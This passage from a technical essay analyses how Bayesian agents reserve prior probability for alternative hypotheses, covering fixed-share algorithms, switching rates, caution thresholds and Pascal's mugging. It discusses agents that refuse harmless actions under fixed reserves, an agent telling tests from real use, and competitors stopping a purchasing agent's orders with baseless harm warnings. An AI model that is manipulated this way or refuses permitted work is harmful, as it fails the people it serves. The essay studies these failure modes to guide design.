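By the dominance inequality, the mixed prior's total log loss exceeds the original prior's by at most −ln(1 − epsilon). The alternative's log odds start at −4.6 nats, or about 1 to 99, and rise by 0.1 nats per observation, so the odds are even after 46 observations.

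Mixing can add −ln(1 − epsilon) nats to the agent's loss on each observation, but it adds that much only if the reserve gave zero probability to what happened. In this example the alternative is nearly as good as the main model, so mixing adds about 1 nat over 1,000 observations. But if the main model is wrong, mixing barely helps. The agent loses 0.099 nats per observation instead of 0.1, and this never improves because, as Koolen and de Rooij point out, no learning occurs in such a mixture. Mixing suits weather forecasters because their models fail on isolated days.

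Making a prior reserve smaller has almost no benefit. Reducing epsilon from 0.01 to 10^-6 lowers the loss from holding the reserve from a hundredth of a nat to a millionth, but recovery takes about 138 observations instead of 46. If the main model is wrong, the longer delay can add 9.2 nats of loss.

If the alternative has a chance f of being right, the expected cost of a prior reserve is

(1 − f) × ln[1/(1 − epsilon)] + f × ln(1/epsilon)

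The average log loss is lowest when epsilon equals f. If f is 5 percent, a reserve of 1 percent raises the loss only about 0.04 nats above that minimum, and a reserve of 10^-6 raises it about 0.49 nats. A designer who cares only about total log loss therefore doesn't need to know f very accurately.

The reserve matters more if an agent has to divide it. When a million alternatives share 1 percent equally, each starts at 10^-8 and needs about 184 observations to become as probable as the leading hypothesis. More informative observations shorten recovery times proportionally. To halve a recovery time of 46 observations, a designer could raise epsilon from 1 percent to about 9 percent, or find observations that carry 0.2 nats each.

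### How a prior reserve wears away

Reserving probability in the prior protects an agent best at the start, before much evidence has accumulated. Suppose two hypotheses begin with equal probability, and 1,000 observations favour the first by 0.1 nats each. The odds for the first are then e^100 to 1, or about 3 × 10^43 to 1. If the world changes and every later observation favours the second hypothesis by the same amount, the agent needs another 1,000 observations to return to even odds. Starting the second hypothesis at 1 percent instead of 50 percent would have added only 46 observations to this delay.

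Bayes' rule gives the correct answer if the same one of the two hypotheses is right throughout, as the agent assumes. But the right one can change. An agent may well spend 1,000 observations in a test before someone connects it to a real network.

The same delay can occur when nothing in the world changes. Van Erven, Grünwald and de Rooij (2008), in *Catching Up Faster by Switching Sooner*, had two simple models predict *The Picture of Dorian Gray* one character at a time. One model used only the previous character, and the other used the previous two. The simpler model had less to learn and predicted better for about the first 100,000 characters, which put it about 40,000 bits ahead. After that the other model predicted better, but a Bayesian average of the two kept giving the simpler one most of the weight until about the 310,000th character, when the other had made up the deficit. By then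 the average had lost about 40,000 bits compared with switching at the right time.

A better prior would not have prevented this. Even prior odds of a million to one in favour of the more complex model would have offset only 20 bits of its 40,000-bit deficit. Van Erven and colleagues note that both models are crude and serve only as an illustration, but they report the same pattern with more realistic ones.

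### The fixed-share algorithm

Herbster and Warmuth (1998), in *Tracking the Best Expert*, introduced an algorithm called fixed share for cases where the best forecaster changes over time. An "expert" in this literature is any source of forecasts, such as a hypothesis. For N hypotheses, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Give each hypothesis a weight of 1/N.
2. Forecast with the weighted average of their predictions.
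3. When the observation arrives, update the weights by Bayes' rule.
4. Take a share s from each hypothesis and divide it equally among the others. A hypothesis with weight w then has a weight of (1 − s)w + s(1 − w)/(N − 1).
5. Return to step 2.

Suppose s is 1 percent and Bayes' rule has just reduced one of two hypotheses to a weight of 0.1 percent. That hypothesis keeps 99 percent of its weight and receives 1 percent of the other's 99.9 percent, so it enters the next forecast with about 1.1 percent. Even a hypothesis reduced to zero would get 1 percent back. Fixed share can therefore undo the effect of an observation that wrongly ruled out a hypothesis, provided the software still computes what the hypothesis predicts.

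Bousquet, in *A Note on Parameter Tuning for On-line Shifting Algorithms*, shows that the algorithm follows from Bayes' rule if the agent considers whole sequences of hypotheses. The agent supposes that the right hypothesis changes with probability s at every step, and that each of the others is equally likely to replace it. A sequence covering T observations with k changes then has the prior probability

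(1/N) × [s/(N − 1)]^k × (1 − s)^(T − k − 1)

By the dominance inequality, the agent's total log loss can exceed that of the best such sequence by at most minus the logarithm of this probability:

ln N + k ln(N − 1) + k ln(1/s) + (T − k − 1) ln[1/(1 − s)]

Herbster and Warmuth bound the agent's regret in log loss rather than reward. Not knowing which hypothesis to start with adds ln N to the bound. Each change adds ln(1/s) for the change itself and ln(N − 1) for not knowing which hypothesis comes next. Each step without a change adds a small amount.

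Suppose two hypotheses start with equal weight and the switching rate is 1 percent. If the better hypothesis stays the same for the first 1,000 observations, fixed share loses at most 0.69 + 999 × 0.01005, or about 10.7 nats, relative to it, while ordinary updating loses at most 0.69. If the better hypothesis then changes, the previously weaker one has a weight of at least 1 percent under fixed share and needs at most about 46 observations to reach even odds. Over 2,000 observations with one change in the middle, fixed share loses at most 25.4 nats relative to the best sequence of hypotheses, while ordinary updating loses 100.

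The actual recovery is faster here. When each observation carries only 0.1 nats, the sharing keeps the weaker hypothesis at about 9.5 percent, and that hypothesis reaches even odds after 18 observations. But the sharing also prevents the agent from ever becoming more than about 90 percent confident in the right hypothesis.

The problem is worse with weaker evidence. If each observation carries 0.01 nats and s is 1 percent, the agent's confidence in the right hypothesis levels off at about 62 percent, because at that switching rate it forgets old evidence as fast as new evidence arrives. Ordinary updating would reach 99 percent after 460 observations. An agent that can only use realistic details to judge whether it is in a good test would have this problem, because each detail carried about 0.009 nats in the earlier example.

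*A Closer Look at Adaptive Regret* (Adamskiy, Koolen and colleagues, 2016) derives the most that fixed share can lose over any stretch of observations. With two hypotheses and a constant rate of 1 percent, fixed share loses at most 4.6 nats over a stretch that begins after the first observation, plus 0.01 nats for each observation after the first in that stretch. This worst case occurs when one observation completely rules out one hypothesis and the next rules out the other. Adding up the bounds for the separate stretches gives Herbster and Warmuth's bound for the whole sequence. *Tracking a Small Set of Experts in Online Convex Optimization* (2026) uses the same step for decisions that can vary continuously.

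Adamskiy and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can limit the loss when a trusted hypothesis fails without risking a small loss when it is right. Suppose an agent has two hypotheses and wants to lose at most 4.6 nats if the one it trusts fails at the next observation. It must then give the other at least 1 percent, which leaves at most 99 percent for the one it trusts. If the trusted hypothesis is right and the other gave the observation zero probability, the agent loses at least 0.01 nats. It has to accept this risk at every step to keep the protection. They also show that for any worst-case guarantee an algorithm has, some version of fixed share has one at least as good.

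### Choosing the switching rate

Bousquet notes that if the best hypothesis changes k times in T observations, the rate that gives the best bound is k/(T − 1). If there is one change in 10,000 observations, the best rate is about 0.01 percent, and a rate of 1 percent adds about 95 nats to the bound. To choose the best rate, the agent would need to know in advance how often its model will fail.

An agent can lower the rate over time. The table uses Adamskiy and colleagues' formulas for two hypotheses that start with equal probability, where t is the index of the observation. Evidence again arrives at 0.1 nats per observation.

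| Switching rate | Most it can cost over 1,000 observations | Most it can cost over a million | Observations to reverse after 1,000 | Observations to reverse after a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Bayes' rule) | 0.7 nats | 0.7 nats | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 percent | 10.7 nats | 10,051 nats | 46 | 46 |
| 1/t | 7.6 nats | 14.5 nats | 69 | 138 |
| 1/t² | 1.4 nats | 1.4 nats | 138 | 276 |

The reversal times for the three positive rates are upper limits. The rate of 1/t² adds at most 0.7 nats of loss relative to Bayes' rule, however long the agent runs, and it cuts the reversal time after a million observations from a million further observations to 276. But its protection still weakens as the agent gets older. Adamskiy and colleagues prove that an agent can't have fixed limits on both its total extra loss and its loss after a late change. A designer who needs the agent to recover just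 as fast in its tenth year as in its first has to accept an extra loss that keeps growing.

An agent can also learn the rate from its observations. Bousquet puts a prior on the rate and shows that this adds at most ln 2 + ½ ln(T − 1) nats to the bound for the best rate. For 10,000 observations that is 5.3 nats, compared with the 95 for guessing 1 percent. However, this method takes more computation, because the algorithm has to keep a separate set of weights for every possible number of changes so far.

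Researchers usually save computation by running fixed share at several rates and weighting the results by performance. *Safe Portfolio Learning from Untrusted Predictions* (2026), a paper on investment, does this because the right rate can't be known in advance. Twenty rates, each half the previous one, would cover the range from one half to about one in a million. For log loss, starting them with equal weights adds at most ln 20, or about 3 nats, to the loss of the best rate. *Dynamic Regret in Online Convex Optimization with Indicator Switching Costs* (2026) combines fixed-share learners that work on different time scales, for problems where changing actions itself carries a penalty. A learner leaves its weights unchanged if its time scale is too short to justify that penalty.

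*Policy-Controlled Generalized Share* (2026) has a neural network choose both the sharing rate and where the shared weight goes. If the network sends a fraction q of the shared weight to the hypothesis that is about to become right, the penalty for identifying that hypothesis is ln(1/q) nats. With a million hypotheses, the penalty is 13.8 nats under equal sharing but only 0.7 if the network sends half the shared weight to the right one. The penalty becomes infinite if q is zero. A network trained on past changes might send little or no weight to a hypothesis that has never been needed, so a designer would still have to reserve a small part of the shared weight for equal distribution.

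Having more hypotheses also increases how much each change adds to the bound. *Forecasting Inflation with Microdata* (2026), which uses fixed share to combine forecasting models, advises adding a model only if it improves the forecasts by more than it adds to the bound. The same framework lets a forecaster add a new model with an initial weight of zero, since the sharing step will raise that weight.

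All these figures are for log loss. *Adaptive Bayesian Online Learning via Expert Aggregation* (2026) gives regret rates for K hypotheses, T observations and m changes. The regret grows like m ln(KT) for log loss and similar measures, but like the square root of Tm ln(KT) for bounded losses in general. For 10 hypotheses, 10,000 observations and one change, the two rates are about 12 and 340, leaving out constant factors. A small regret in log loss therefore doesn't guarantee a small regret in money.

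### Returning to hypotheses that worked before

With a million alternatives and a switching rate of 1 percent, fixed share guarantees each alternative a weight of only 10^-8, so recovery can again take 184 observations. *Tracking a Small Set of Experts by Mixing Past Posteriors* (Bousquet and Warmuth, 2002) describes an algorithm that shortens recovery when the agent keeps returning to the same few hypotheses. It mixes the agent's earlier posteriors into the current one with total weight s, so a hypothesis that once did well keeps more weight than one that never did.

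In the simplest version, the agent mixes in 1 percent of the average of all its past posteriors at every step. If a hypothesis had nearly all the weight for a fifth of the observations so far, it gets back at least 0.2 percent at each step (1 percent of one fifth) and can recover in about 62 observations instead of 184. This could help an agent that alternates between tests and real use, because it would keep enough probability on both possibilities to recover either one sooner.

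One test used artificial data with 20,000 forecasters. The best forecaster changed every 200 rounds, in the order 1, 2, 1, 2, 3, 1, 2. Ordinary updating settled on forecaster 1 and failed to switch when another became best. Fixed share recovered after every change, with roughly the same loss each time. Mixing past posteriors recovered faster whenever an earlier forecaster became best again. When the data instead cycled through ten forecasters, mixing past posteriors did slightly worse than fixed share during the first cycle, because it reserved probability for earlier forecasters while each new best forecaster was one it had not yet followed.

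Fixed share can also do worse than ordinary updating. In another experiment, one forecaster was best for 200 rounds at a time, and another was best for the 50 rounds in between. Those 50 rounds were too short for fixed share to raise the second forecaster's weight, so reserving weight for a switch increased its loss without any benefit. With mixed posteriors, the second forecaster's weight built up from one short period to the next, and after five of these periods the algorithm could use that forecaster. Bousquet and Warmuth set each algorithm's parameters to their best values in advance, which a real agent could not do. *Improved Regret Bounds for Tracking Experts with Memory* (2021) improves the guarantees with a mixing scheme that gives exponentially less weight to older posteriors.

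An agent might instead expect to change its mind a few times and then stay with one hypothesis. Van Erven and colleagues designed their switch distribution, a prior over sequences of models, for this case. In the form Koolen and de Rooij describe, it gives every change some probability of being the last. When predicting the text of *Dorian Gray*, it started to follow a model almost as soon as that model began to predict better.

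van Erven and colleagues were trying to settle a dispute between two standard ways of choosing a statistical model. The criterion called AIC tends to give better predictions, while the one called BIC is sure to find the smallest correct model eventually, if there is one. They presented the switch distribution as a way to get both advantages. *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (2019) concludes that it almost does, with predictions that fall short of the best rate by a factor that grows extremely slowly. But it is a poor fit for an agent whose situation may change at any time, because the probability that no more changes will come keeps growing as long as none does.

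### When caution pays

Forecasting costs don't tell a designer how large a reserve has to be to change what the agent does. Suppose an action brings a benefit B if the main model is right and a loss L if the alternative is right, while doing nothing brings zero. If the agent currently gives the alternative a probability r, the expected value of acting is

(1 − r) × B − r × L

This is negative when r is greater than B/(B + L), so the agent should hold back above that threshold. For the agent that stood to gain 1 or lose 99 by attacking a target, the threshold is 1 percent. If the loss is a million times the benefit, the threshold is about one in a million.

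The threshold applies to r at the moment of the decision, which may differ greatly from the original epsilon. Carey's faulty agent needed a reserve of only about half a percent because the human's order then raised it to 35 percent. Evidence for the main model lowers r. Suppose the reserve starts at 1 percent, the harm from a mistake would be a million times the benefit, and each ordinary observation favours the main model by 0.1 nats. After about 92 observations, r falls below one in a million and the agent stops being careful.

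A designer could prevent this by setting the switching rate equal to the threshold. With two hypotheses, a rate of one in a million keeps r from falling below one in a million and adds at most about 1 nat of log loss per million observations. The larger drawback is lost opportunities, because if r never falls below the threshold, the agent never takes the action, however many times it would have been harmless. A 1 percent switching rate would make the agent refuse every action whose possible harm is more than 99 times its benefit, even if experience had shown the probability of harm to be far below 1 percent.

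An agent may also be able to check which model is right before acting. If the check settles the question and reduces the payoff by c, checking is worth (1 − r)B − c. That is better than acting at once if rL is greater than c, and better than doing nothing if (1 − r)B is greater than c. If B is 1, L is 99 and c is 0.1, the agent should check whenever r is between about 0.1 and 90 percent. When c is small, the agent can therefore respond to a much smaller reserve than it would need to abandon the action.

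### Pascal's mugging

As L grows, the threshold B/(B + L) approaches zero, so any positive probability can decide what the agent does if the stakes attached to it are large enough. The best-known illustration is Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment that Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced in a blog post. In his version, a mugger threatens to kill an astronomical number of people. As EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* points out, unlike Pascal's wager, the problem involves no infinite values.

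*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) replaces the threat with a promise. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and offers to return the next day with ten times its contents. Pascal refuses, and puts the chance that the mugger will keep his word at one in a thousand. The mugger then offers 2,000 times the contents. Pascal refuses again, because he thinks the mugger is much less likely to deliver a sum that large.

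The mugger next claims to have magical powers, and asks Pascal how likely it is that he has them and will use them to keep any promise, however generous. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion, or 10^-16. After hearing this, the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life in exchange for a wallet worth one happy day. The expected gain is 10^-16 × 10^18 − 1, or 99 days, so Pascal hands over the wallet.

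Pascal's mistake may be that he gave every promise of happy days the same probability, whatever its size. When the offer was money, he lowered the probability as the sum grew, and that protected him. Robin Hanson proposed a general version of this rule, called a leverage penalty. If the probability of being able to deliver X happy days is at most proportional to 1/X, a larger promise never has a larger expected value. Wikipedia's *Pascal's mugging* reports Yudkowsky's criticism that the penalty could apply even to hypotheses probable enough to take seriously. The penalty also slows learning. A claim with a prior of 10^-18 needs 41 nats of evidence to reach even odds, but one with a prior of 10^-1000 needs 2,300 nats, or 23,000 observations at 0.1 nats each.

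Another reply limits utility instead of probability. Bostrom's Pascal says his utility has no upper bound. If he valued no future at more than a billion happy days, the mugger's offer would be worth at most a ten-millionth of a day. But an agent with such a limit becomes indifferent between outcomes beyond it, even if one saves far more people than the other.

The agent could also ignore probabilities below some cutoff when it makes decisions, but keep them in its beliefs. This is safer than setting them to zero in the prior, because evidence can still raise them. But the result depends on how finely the agent divides the possibilities. A 1 percent chance of disaster might consist of 100 billion scenarios with a probability of 10^-13 each. An agent with a cutoff of 10^-12 that judged them one by one would ignore all of them.

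If some other being were equally likely to reward Pascal just as richly for keeping his wallet, the two possible rewards would cancel and only the value of the wallet would matter. Some argue that this is Pascal's situation, since he has no reason to favor the mugger's promise. But with 10^18 days at stake, the two probabilities would have to match to within about 10^-18, and the mugger's words are at least slight evidence for his promise.

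Refusing to give in to threats is not enough either. *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* argues that an agent can defeat Yudkowsky's mugger by committing in advance to ignore blackmail, but that this fails against Bostrom's mugger, who offers a trade. Wikipedia also mentions refusing to state a probability until the mugger names the payout. That might help a person, but someone with a copy of an AI agent could find out from the copy how the agent responds to such offers.

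An agent shouldn't dismiss every argument that multiplies a small probability by a large stake. Some of these arguments have been compared on the EA Forum to the ordinary case for voting in an election. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, the mugger claims no magical powers and asks for a pint of beer, citing plausible facts about humanity's long-term future and the tiny chance that an everyday action will affect it. So an agent can't reject this argument just by giving magical powers a very low probability.

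### Exploiting an agent's reserve

In *Notes on Pascal's mugging*, Branwen (2009) compares an agent that accepts such offers to a money pump, which others can exploit for profit. Reserves that a designer adds for safety can be exploited in the same way. Suppose a purchasing agent gives a 1 percent probability to any serious warning that its work is causing hidden harm. A competitor can stop an order by claiming, without evidence, that it will do damage worth 100 times its benefit, because the expected damage outweighs the expected benefit at any probability above 1/101, just under 1 percent.

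The methods that help an agent recover can make this worse. Suppose someone investigates each warning afterwards, and each one that proves false counts as 0.1 nats of evidence against the next. If the agent keeps its reserve in the prior, the reserve falls to about 0.4 percent after ten false warnings, and the competitor then has to claim damage of about 270 times the benefit. With a switching rate of 1 percent, the reserve rises to about 9.5 percent and stays there, so a claim of ten times the benefit works every time. If nobody investigates, even a reserve in the prior doesn't shrink, because an agent that cancels every order never finds out that the orders were harmless, much like Leike and Hutter's agent that never left its routine.

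A better defence is to decide in advance how the reserve depends on the size of the harm. Suppose the agent gives a probability of 0.1/L to a harm L times as large as the benefit, so that a harm of 10 times the benefit gets 1 percent and a harm of 1,000 times gets 0.01 percent. The expected harm is then a tenth of the benefit whatever number the competitor names, so a bare claim can't stop the order. To stop it, the agent would need evidence that is more than 10 times as likely if the harm is real as if it isn't. A message that the competitor would send in either case doesn't meet that standard.

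An agent can also respond to a doubtful warning by asking a person instead of cancelling the order. If asking loses a tenth of the order's benefit, a false warning does a tenth of the damage it would do if the agent cancelled. Someone who can send warnings for free could still send enough to use up the time of the person the agent asks.
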